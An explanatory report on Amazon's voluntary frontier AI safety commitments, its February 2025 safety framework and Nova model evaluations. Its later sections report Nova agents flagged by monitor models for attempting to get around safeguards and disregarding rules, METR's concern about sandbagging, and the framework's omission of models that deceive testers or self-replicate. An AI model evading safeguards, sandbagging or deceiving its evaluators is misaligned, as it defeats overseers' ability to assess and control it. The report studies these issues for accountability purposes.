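# Amazon's frontier AI safety commitments under Rohit Prasad's AGI organization

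## What did Amazon promise in 2023 and 2024, and what was Rohit Prasad's role?

Amazon builds its own large AI models and sells access to models from other developers. Since 2023 it has made several public promises about the safety of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. It joined a set of voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023 and a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In February 2025 it published its own Frontier Model Safety Framework.

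For most of that period, Amazon's most ambitious models came from a group it calls its AGI organization. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Rohit Prasad, a machine-learning researcher who had helped build the Alexa voice assistant, led the group from 2023 to the end of 2025, and under him it produced the Nova family of models. Other executives have run it since. In December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

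### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight promises on AI. In his speech he referred to one executive from each company. Amazon's was Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Amazon named no executive in its own announcement that day.

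The full list is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. Carry out internal and external red teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model before others do. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, and bias.
2. Share information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, through a forum that they would set up or join.
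3. Protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) against theft, by limiting access to staff whose job requires it and by running a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or provenance data so that users can tell whether audio or visual content came from an AI.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, the safety evaluations behind it, and the results of adversarial testing.
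7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and early cancer detection.

A scope clause above the list of eight promises narrows it considerably. Promises that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Titan was Amazon's own model family, but these promises don't cover it because it is part of the frontier that a model must exceed. The clause limits five of the eight promises (red teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and the public reports).

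The meaning of "current" is less clear. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took the clause to cover the next generation of models, those stronger than anything on the market that July. Amazon described the promises in much the same way. On this reading, the threshold stays where it was in July 2023, and most serious models of the following two years would have exceeded it, probably including some of Amazon's. If the threshold instead rises with the industry, a company that always trails its rivals would never have to report on a new model. The wording ("any currently released models", followed by a list of names) fits a fixed threshold better, though the White House did not say explicitly which it meant.

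### What Amazon told the UK in autumn 2023

None of the eight promises contains a condition under which a company would stop developing or deploying a model. A few months later, the British government invited AI companies to describe their safety policies ahead of its AI Safety Summit. One of its questions was when a company would consider it unsafe to continue deploying or, as appropriate, developing a model.

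Amazon did not name such a condition in its answer. It said in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) that AWS judged its Titan models against a baseline, such as what a malicious actor could already do with internet access alone, and had found no added safety risk. This is an early form of what the field calls uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other available resources. Amazon thought the science still lacked, among other things, an agreed definition of a "capability" and a way to measure one. It also wanted a better account of how capability relates to risk, since in its view capability does not necessarily bring risk.

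The answer was reasonable for Titan. The White House text listed the Titan text models alongside GPT-4, which seems to overrate them, since Amazon was still offering them only to selected customers in a limited preview. Elsewhere in the submission, Amazon described its existing practices, including outside red-teaming vendors, a channel for vulnerability reports, and automatic filters on the inputs and outputs of models on Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models. These are ordinary product-safety measures, and they leave open what Amazon would do with a model that did add risk.

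### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Seoul commitments were meant to close that gap. On 21 May 2024 the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed sixteen organisations that had agreed to them, including all seven that had made the White House commitments, Samsung, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The preamble repeats the eight White House promises almost word for word as current best practice, and eight numbered paragraphs then go further.

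The first commits companies to assessing the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider both what the model can do and how well their safeguards work.

Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models come to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give concrete examples, and take input from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate (for Amazon, the United States). According to a further note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out the vaguest definitions. Under paragraph III, the company explains how it will find and apply mitigations, including changes to the model's behaviour and security for unreleased weights.

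Under Paragraph IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold may develop or deploy it further only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House text contains no comparable promise. Paragraph V commits companies to keep improving their ability to meet the preceding commitments.

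The last three paragraphs cover governance and openness. Companies agree to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for safety (VI). They agree to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society (VII). They also agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework (VIII). Read literally, this last paragraph lets a company comply by saying that none of these groups take part.

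Every signatory also had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government stressed in its press release that the thresholds would come out before that meeting. Amazon published its framework that month.

Paragraph IV is the most important part of the Seoul text, but it depends entirely on paragraph II, which lets each company set its own thresholds. A company that sets them high enough will never have to stop anything. Each company also judges whether its own model has crossed them, with outside evaluation only "as appropriate". The text defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This is wider than the White House clause because it includes models that only equal the most advanced. But the standard moves with the industry, and a model that lags well behind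 the leaders falls outside it.

### Can anyone enforce these promises?

The 2023 and 2024 commitments are both explicitly voluntary, and neither includes a penalty, an inspector or a complaints process. The companies intended to keep the White House promises until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the change of president in 2025 did not by itself end them. The Associated Press pointed out on the first day, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that some of these promises called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

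The Seoul commitments did not solve that problem, because the accountability in paragraph VI is internal to each company. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had led an international report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the commitments as an important step, but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The companies did promise to produce a framework by a set date. Outsiders can see whether the framework exists and compare it with the eight paragraphs, which gives the voluntary promise some value.

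### Prasad and the AGI organization

Prasad spent nearly 14 years at Raytheon BBN Technologies, where he led machine-learning research for government and commercial use, according to Boston University's short biography, *Rohit Prasad*. He joined Amazon in 2013, when Alexa was in its early days, and became its head scientist. In November 2022 he took charge of all of Alexa after two senior executives left.

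In the summer of 2023, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff in an email that the company would "pool some resources centrally to build our most ambitious LLMs" (large language models), and that Prasad would lead the team and report to Jassy. *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023), an article on the news site Voicebot, quoted the leaked email on 3 August, thirteen days after the White House event. The article does not date the email, but Jassy described the move as still to come, so Amazon very probably made the White House pledge before Prasad's appointment, and certainly before the appointment was public.

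No record has surfaced of Prasad signing or speaking for either set of commitments. Selipsky represented Amazon at the White House. The published Seoul text lists companies but no individuals, so it is unclear who agreed on Amazon's behalf. By then Prasad had run the AGI organization for most of a year and had direct access to Jassy, so Amazon may well have consulted him, though this is a guess. Amazon made the promises as a company, and Prasad is connected to them because his group built the models most likely to fall under them.

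Wayt (2025), in *Amazon Org Chart*, counted eight former Alexa employees among Prasad's ten direct reports in June 2025. The main outside hires were several leaders of the AI startup Adept, who joined Amazon in the summer of 2024. Amazon released the first Nova models that December and four more, the Nova 2 generation, a year later. Jassy said Prasad's organization built twelve foundation models in all. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, recalled two years of press reports that the Alexa and AGI efforts had fallen behind competitors.

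### What Prasad said about AGI and safety

Prasad spoke readily about AGI, mostly as a product. In September 2023 he told Albergotti (2023), in *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?*, that AGI means an AI "capable of any tasks that you want it to do". He said Amazon had just brought its work towards AGI into a formal organization under him. He called himself an optimist and predicted new types of jobs and "a much better planet if AGI does its things right".

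Prasad used the word "align" several times in that interview. AI safety researchers generally use it to mean that an AI pursues the goals its developers intend, including when it is powerful enough to do great damage. Prasad was concerned with more everyday behavior. If someone says "Alexa, it's hot in here", a chatbot might suggest a trip to the beach, whereas Alexa should offer to turn down the house's thermostat. He wanted models that don't hallucinate and that do the right thing when they control real devices. These are safety concerns of a kind, but very different from the severe risks in the Seoul text.

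A year later Chow (2024), in *Rohit Prasad*, a profile for *Time*, described AGI as his "north star". Prasad wrote to the magazine that the pursuit of "the most advanced, trusted and sustainable AI" mattered, not the number of years it took. In December 2024, when others were debating whether language models had stopped improving, he told a conference run by Fortune (2024) that "every time we come close to a wall, there's a new dimension". At an October 2025 event, which the investment firm Madrona wrote up in *Inside Amazon’s Model Factory*, he said one milestone on the way to AGI was an AI that can do everything a person can do through a computer, at expert level. By December 2025 he was objecting to Silicon Valley's habit of portraying AGI as "some kind of a god power", GeekWire reported, and preferred to speak of generally intelligent systems that customers could specialize.

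None of these remarks is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but they are a small sample from more than two years in the job, and he may have discussed such risks elsewhere.

"None of these benchmarks are real", Prasad told Heath (2025) in *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*, published on 2 December 2025. In context, he was criticizing leaderboards that rank models by performance, not the benchmarks companies use to test for dangerous capabilities. Heath noted that the previous version of Nova ranked 79th on one such leaderboard, LMArena. Prasad argued that scores are comparable only if every developer trains on the same data and nobody has seen the test questions, and that neither condition holds. A day later, in SiliconANGLE's *Nova Forge aims to close AI’s domain knowledge gap* (2025), he made a similar complaint about models whose public benchmarks "look great" until a business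 tries to build with them.

So Prasad meant capability tests, which he said were failing to show "the real power of these models". If they underestimate general ability, a test for help with a cyberattack could also underestimate what a model can do, though Prasad did not draw that conclusion himself. In such a test, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

### After Prasad

On 17 December 2025, two weeks after the Nova 2 launch, Jassy told staff that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year. In the memo, which Amazon published, he combined the AGI organization, chip development and quantum computing into one unit. Peter DeSantis, who had spent 27 years at Amazon and led the launch of its core cloud-computing service, would run the unit and report to Jassy. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who joined Amazon in 2024 with other founders of the startup Covariant,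 would lead the team that builds the base model. Jassy did not mention the safety commitments. Prasad became chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics on 7 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026).

In June 2026, soon after taking over, DeSantis told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" on the biggest and hardest workloads, according to Stan (2026), *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*. He hoped they would be mentioned among the leading models within the coming year.

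This was a commercial admission, but it also matters for the promises, because both sets of commitments depend on whether a model is at the frontier. If Nova never was, Amazon could argue that much of what it signed never applied to Nova. That argument would be awkward, since Amazon (2025) had marketed the Nova 2 generation as "four new frontier Nova models" only six months earlier, and DeSantis limited his remark to the heaviest workloads. The two texts wouldn't settle the dispute, because neither includes a benchmark or an amount of computing power that would qualify a model as frontier.

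In July 2026 Amazon cut jobs in the AGI division and closed its AGI Lab, the research group it had formed around the Adept hires. Business Insider reported on 28 July that the company was also phasing out most of the Nova line. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) listed the top-tier models Premier and Omni among those affected, along with Canvas, which generates images, and Reel, which generates video. Existing customers could keep using them for the time being, in what some staff called "keep the lights on" mode, but several were approaching end-of-life deadlines, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Amazon moved the resources to Abbeel's group, now called Frontier Model Research, which was to build a single new flagship model in time for re:Invent, the annual AWS conference.

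## What does Amazon's safety framework require, and who decides?

The Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025 is eight pages long, and three of those describe Amazon's existing security practices. In the rest, Amazon promises not to deploy its own frontier models that exceed certain risk thresholds unless it has appropriate safeguards in place. It says this is consistent with its Seoul commitments and thanks METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for feedback during drafting.

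### The three thresholds

A Critical Capability Threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which Amazon may not publicly deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Amazon sets one for each of three domains.

A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. The instruction must also provide "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. Read literally, the threshold excludes a model that teaches a novice to make a weapon but not to use it, and a model that makes only trained biologists more dangerous.

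To qualify under offensive cyber operations, a model must give material uplift to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. The uplift must help that person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their development and exploitation. A model that only automated attacks on known vulnerabilities would not qualify, regardless of the damage it caused.

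A model meets the threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D) only if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the making and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risk, for instance by speeding up work on CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Uplift is not a criterion, so a model that did 90% of a laboratory's research would still fall below the threshold.

None of the thresholds includes a number. Amazon does not say how much uplift is material, or how often a novice must succeed before the result counts as reliable. The wording probably still meets the Seoul requirement that a breach be assessable, but the outcome depends heavily on who assesses it. The framework also has no lower tier that would trigger lighter precautions earlier.

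### From the first test to the launch decision

Amazon promises to test its frontier models during training, before deployment, and again before any major update that could meaningfully improve a deployed model. The process starts with a maximal capability evaluation, which looks for the most that a model can do in a dangerous domain. Amazon lists three methods for it:

- Automated benchmarks, both public ones and private test sets that Amazon builds with experts.
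- Expert red teaming, by Amazon's own staff, outside vendors and academics.
- Uplift studies with human participants.

Amazon expects that one test will rarely be enough and plans to use several. It gives no rule for combining the results, so if the red teamers are worried but the benchmark scores are low, someone has to make a judgement. It also doesn't commit to any particular effort to bring out hidden abilities, such as training away a model's refusals before testing it.

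If the model has reached a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards and then run a safeguards evaluation to test whether they reduce the risk enough. Safeguards would pass, in Amazon's example, if malicious actors could no longer reliably get the dangerous capability out of the model. If the safeguards fail, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has added better ones. Senior leaders review the results as part of a go/no-go decision.

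The governance section is stricter. In it, Amazon writes that frontier models will undergo both evaluations before deployment and "may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied", without mentioning a threshold. Taken literally, this requires a safeguards evaluation for every frontier model, even one with no dangerous capabilities. The two passages are not quite consistent, though the rest of the document suggests that Amazon meant only models that reach a threshold.

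### Uplift compared with what?

The thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyber operations depend on what people could do without the model. An invented example shows how much that baseline matters. Suppose researchers give novices a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and 10% succeed with web search alone, 35% with a rival company's free model, and 40% with Amazon's new model.

Amazon's model raises the success rate by 30 percentage points over web search, quadrupling it, and by 5 points over the free rival. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of either difference would be about 6 or 7 points, so the study would easily detect the 30-point gap but could not reliably distinguish the 5-point gap from chance. An 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level would require nearly 1,500 people per group.

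The framework doesn't make clear which comparison to use. Amazon counts uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which read literally includes free chatbots and so favours the 5-point answer. But the example Amazon gives is internet search. A footnote defines uplift studies as comparing people who have the model with people who don't, but doesn't specify what the second group may use instead. Even with web search as the baseline, Amazon could argue that a 40% success rate isn't "reliable".

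There is a decent argument for counting the rival, since holding back Amazon's model prevents little harm if people can already get nearly the same help for free. But every company can argue this way. A third developer could release a model with a 45% success rate and point out that it adds only 5 points to Amazon's. The rate would climb from 35% to 45% and beyond without any single release adding much.

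The rival's model may also become unavailable. InfoQ (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive. The models had been available on AWS for three days. A baseline that includes a hosted model can therefore drop suddenly, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It would make sense to count only open-weight rivals, but Amazon does not distinguish them from hosted ones.

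California's legislators dealt with a similar question in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A developer therefore can't use the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information. A similar phrase in Amazon's framework would settle most of the question.

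### The safeguards

Amazon divides its safeguards into safety measures, which stop users from drawing out a dangerous capability, and security measures, which stop people from stealing the model or disabling its protections.

Amazon first reviews the training data to remove material that could lead to unsafe behaviour. It then aligns the model by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and training it further on human feedback, using data it prepares with domain experts. It also trains models to resist customers' attempts to undo this alignment through their own fine-tuning. After release, Amazon uses an incident process to deal with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections).

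Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire that companies fill in voluntarily, describes how filters work while the text-producing Nova models are in use. The service filters the user's prompt, adds retrieved information if the customer has asked for it, runs the model to produce an answer, and filters the answer before returning it.

These filters are part of Amazon's service, not the model weights, so anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave them out. Amazon (2026) has released Ergo's weights, and downloaded copies come with only the protections built in through training. The framework has no separate rules for open-weight releases.

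To protect model weights, Amazon keeps its computing clusters on isolated networks and encrypts model data and intermediate copies. Staff who work with a model must belong to an approved group and log in from a company-managed device with a hardware security key. Amazon also runs background checks, watches for unusual access by employees, and requires two people to approve any change to code.

All of these are current practices. Amazon describes its security controls as a baseline and says it is developing more advanced ones for when models approach the thresholds. It doesn't specify the advanced controls, so a reader can't tell what extra protection a model would get for crossing a threshold.

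### Who gets the warning?

If an evaluation exceeds a threshold, the team that ran it must report this to the senior vice president (SVP) for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon names no individuals in the framework. For Nova, the SVP was Prasad until the end of 2025, since his group built the models. The technical report on Nova Premier, for example, lists "Amazon Artificial General Intelligence" as its author. DeSantis now appears to hold the role. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) also describes him as an SVP.

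This executive is also responsible for shipping the model, which is an obvious concern. Prasad had to get Nova to market while the press was reporting that Amazon had fallen behind, and a breached threshold would have meant delay. The testers may also have been part of his organization. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) gave their team's name as Amazon Nova Responsible AI in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, but the name doesn't prove that the team reported to him.

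Still, Amazon could hardly leave out the head of model development, who can hold back a launch and controls the people who would have to retrain the model or strengthen its filters. The other two recipients make it difficult for him to keep a bad result quiet. The security chief is responsible for protecting the company and its customers rather than selling models, and the lawyer has good reason to object when the company is about to break a published promise.

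But neither of them has a veto. "Senior leadership" approves the safeguards and decides whether to launch. Amazon doesn't define that phrase, so it could include the same SVP, and the framework doesn't say what happens if the leaders disagree. No board committee, outside reviewer or government agency takes part. The arrangement therefore protects fairly well against one executive hiding a result, but less well if several executives all want to launch.

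Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold may matter more than any later step. The three recipients get a report only if the testers conclude that it has, and the thresholds are worded so loosely that a team close to the developers could conclude in good faith that a model falls just short. Amazon does say that it will review all evaluation results during the launch process, and it includes the framework in a company-wide governance programme. Amazon described a central Responsible AI Governance team that coordinates policy and compliance across the company. That team might catch a doubtful result, but the framework doesn't give it a role in the launch decision.

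### Where the framework falls short of Seoul

At Seoul, Amazon promised "not to develop or deploy" a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. Amazon writes that its framework will guide both development and launch decisions, but the framework has a procedure only for deployment. If a model crosses a threshold, the only steps it sets out are adding safeguards and not deploying the model. Amazon could therefore follow the framework and still keep training a model that it considered too dangerous to release.

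Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* has a broader condition, requiring safeguards for deploying or developing any model that would contribute substantially to one of Meta's threat scenarios. Amazon has kept its public position close to its own framework. In September 2026, a spokesperson called for companies to release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but did not call for an industry slowdown, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). As far as outsiders can tell, Amazon's Seoul promise to stop development still stands, but the company hasn't explained how it would carry it out.

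Internal use is a related gap. Amazon often writes "deploy" without defining it, but first states the rule using the phrase "publicly deployed". If the rule covers only public deployment, Amazon's own engineers could use a model that had crossed a threshold before any safeguards were ready. This is a particular problem for the threshold on automated AI R&D, because a model that can replace researchers is most useful inside the company that built it and could help produce more dangerous successors without ever being sold. The security measures would make such a model harder to steal, but they don't restrict how Amazon uses it.

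The framework's three domains do not include loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. Amazon defines critical capabilities by the harm they could do "if misused", which assumes a human wrongdoer. The AI R&D threshold comes closest to covering loss of control, but Amazon's stated concern there is that automation would speed up the arrival of models with other dangerous capabilities. A model that deceived its testers or copied itself to another server would not cross any threshold by doing so. The framework has no equivalent of the White House promise on self-replication.

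The framework follows other parts of the Seoul commitments more closely. It assigns responsibilities, uses outside experts for some of the testing, and commits Amazon to publishing information about its safety evaluations with each frontier model launch.

### Other companies' models on Bedrock

The framework covers frontier models "developed by Amazon", not the models from Anthropic and other companies that AWS sells through Bedrock. Some of those are stronger than Amazon's own. On an internal software engineering test, Amazon scored Ergo at 65.4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 78.7. AWS had begun selling the previous version, Fable 5.1, in September.

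The developer sets most of the rules for such models. AWS (2026) explained at the launch that Anthropic has designated Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", which adds requirements for data retention, safety review and access wherever a customer uses it.

Amazon does get involved in the safety of Anthropic's models, though. Jassy raised concerns with senior Trump administration officials about the security risks of Anthropic's most advanced models before the restrictions of June 2026, according to the Austin Globe's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*. When Fable 5 was about to return to Bedrock, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the company's AI red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections. If a request triggers those protections, the service switches to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Herzog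 believed that the result would not give adversaries significant new security capabilities.

This looks a lot like a safeguards evaluation followed by a launch decision, and Herzog's standard resembles an uplift test. But she doesn't mention the framework or its thresholds, and the post contains no test results. Amazon evidently can examine another company's model before selling it, but it hasn't promised to do so.

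### Has Amazon updated the framework?

Amazon promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it "as necessary", which made the first review due by February 2026. No revised version had appeared publicly by early December 2026. Amazon's G7 report of autumn 2025 still linked to the original file, and in January 2026 Krishna and colleagues still used the version published for the Paris summit. Amazon may have reviewed the framework and left it unchanged, since it never promised to announce the outcome of a review.

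Parts of Amazon's framework are now out of date. For example, Amazon lists the AGI SF Lab, which has since closed, among its investments in safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that several competitors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

One of those legal duties comes from SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Amazon easily passes the revenue test, but it is not publicly known whether any of its models passes the computing test.

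If one does, the February 2025 framework is probably not enough. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a covered company's framework must address, among other things, risks from its internal use of models and from models that get around oversight, which are two of the gaps described above. The company must also review its framework every year, publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and follow what it has published. A materially false statement about compliance is illegal unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which is very little for Amazon. Staff who assess safety risks are legally protected if they report serious concerns to the state's attorney general, while Amazon's own procedure gives them no way to bypass senior leadership.

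Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. Amazon has no known equivalent. Its models may fall below the law's computing threshold, it may consider its existing framework sufficient, or such a document may exist but be hard to find.

Amazon signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Companies use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to give regulators a safety framework. They don't generally have to publish the framework in full, so the lack of a public version from Amazon is weak evidence that none exists. Amazon has published a summary of the training data for Nova 2 Lite, last updated on 27 July 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026). The summary covers where the data came from but not severe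 risks.

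## How has Amazon tested its models against the framework?

Amazon has published two detailed evaluations under the framework, one of Nova Premier in July 2025 and one of Nova 2.0 Lite in January 2026. In both, Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release, but it published them after the models were already out. Amazon put Nova Premier on sale at the end of April 2025, about ten weeks before publishing its evaluation. The Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation came eight weeks after the model's publication, which the AI Accountability Lab dates to 2 December 2025. The framework requires testing before deployment. Amazon may well have tested both models in time, but it doesn't give dates for the tests.

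*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports the first evaluation carried out for the Nova Responsible AI team. Prasad was running the AGI organization at the time but is not one of the seven authors. The paper compares Premier with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Two outside organisations reviewed parts of the work: Nemesys Insights on CBRN weapons and METR on automated AI R&D. Nobody outside Amazon reviewed the cyberattack results.

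### Nova Premier: weapons

The team began with question sets. The largest come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Premier answered 84% of the biology questions and 66% of the chemistry questions correctly, slightly more than Pro. Its lead over Pro was larger on laboratory procedure. In each of ProtocolQA's 108 questions, the model has to choose the right correction for a mistake planted in a published protocol. Premier scored 48% and Pro 34%. On BioLP-bench, the model has to find such mistakes and answer in its own words, and another AI grades the answers. Premier scored 23% and Pro 10%.

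Krishna and colleagues pointed out that Premier's knowledge scores are typical of frontier models, which generally get between 40% and 90% on such tests. This is not very reassuring, because a typical model could still be dangerous.

Nemesys then gave Premier 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts blind-scored each answer, presumably without knowing the others' scores or which model had written it. Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18%, and answered the other 78 directly. Those 78 included 44 that the experts had marked as prompts it definitely should not answer, or 61% of all the prompts they had marked this way. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

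Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Krishna and colleagues don't explain what else was needed. It may have been complete instructions, since a novice is less able than an expert to fill in gaps.

The threshold depends on what a non-expert could do with the model's help, but nobody tested that. The team listed uplift studies among its methods, but the Nemesys exercise had experts grade answers rather than comparing people who had the model with people who didn't. The team also did not report separate results for radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon called the Nemesys analysis limited and exploratory, and promised more rigorous studies for later models.

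### Nova Premier: cyberattacks

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Amazon's team gave Premier 40 of these and scored a single response to each. Premier had more security knowledge than Pro, but each model solved one of the 40 alone and three with guidance, according to figures that Krishna and colleagues published in January 2026.

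The transcripts make this result harder to interpret. Premier easily unpacked a compressed program and found the text inside. In a challenge that required a malicious data file, it outlined the attack correctly, but Amazon's content filters stopped it before it wrote the final code. In several cryptography challenges, it described a sound approach but didn't carry it out. The team thought this probably reflected the model's safety training, not a lack of technical knowledge.

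If the team is right about that, the low score underestimates what Premier could do for someone who got past its training and filters. Failure from a lack of skill would be much better evidence that the model is below a capability threshold. Amazon's explanation therefore weakens its own case, although it may also overstate the model's ability, since writing a plausible plan for an attack is much easier than making the attack work.

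Amazon's internal security teams also tried to get Premier to write malware that evades detection and find serious flaws in old, unpatched versions of open-source software. They concluded that Premier met the framework's requirements because it deflected such requests or triggered the filters, but they reported no success rates. This testing is closer to a safeguards evaluation than a maximal capability evaluation.

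### Nova Premier: automated AI research

For the third domain, the team used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. In one task, Premier had to repair a language model with a corrupted component. It inferred much of the model's structure from error messages, then submitted a version that crashed during scoring. In another task, it rebuilt a model using only a short list of permitted operations, and the result was about as good as the starting point.

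Premier was very far from replacing human researchers. In the strongest part of the evaluation, METR re-scored Premier's submissions on six tasks by hand and found that every one either didn't work or was clearly worse than the reference solution. METR also saw no sign that refusals were hiding greater ability.

The team also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model cooperated or competed on a research goal. Other AI models checked for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards, and disregard for the rules. They flagged 32.2% of the Premier agents and 17.4% of the Pro agents. They raised at least one flag in 56% of the scenarios with Premier and 33% of those with Pro.

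Amazon suggested that Premier was more likely to do something worth flagging because it was capable of more complex interactions. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a critical threshold. This was to be expected, because the framework has no threshold for agents that evade safeguards. The flagged behaviour nearly doubled from one model to the next. It could be harmless, but Amazon gave no examples that would let a reader judge.

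METR noticed that Amazon's filters were active during these simulations. It recommended repeating some of the simulations with the safeguards off to rule out "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability. It still judged that Premier had not crossed the threshold and that better prompts or modest fine-tuning were unlikely to change this.

### What changed with Nova 2.0 Lite?

Amazon presented Nova 2 as a family of four models, ranging from "cost-effective everyday reasoning to frontier-level intelligence". The strongest was Nova 2 Pro, which Amazon launched as a preview for selected customers. Krishna and colleagues evaluated Nova 2 Lite because it was the one Amazon had made generally available, and said that reports on the other models would follow when they became generally available too. Under this policy, outside customers can use a stronger model before Amazon publishes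 any evaluation of it.

The new report has scores for all three models on most of the same tests, and adds the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting complex laboratory work with viruses. For Lite, the team took the best result from three levels of reasoning effort.

| Test (% correct or solved) | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82 | 84 | 82 |
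| WMDP, chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-bench | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Capture-the-flag, alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Capture-the-flag, guided | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

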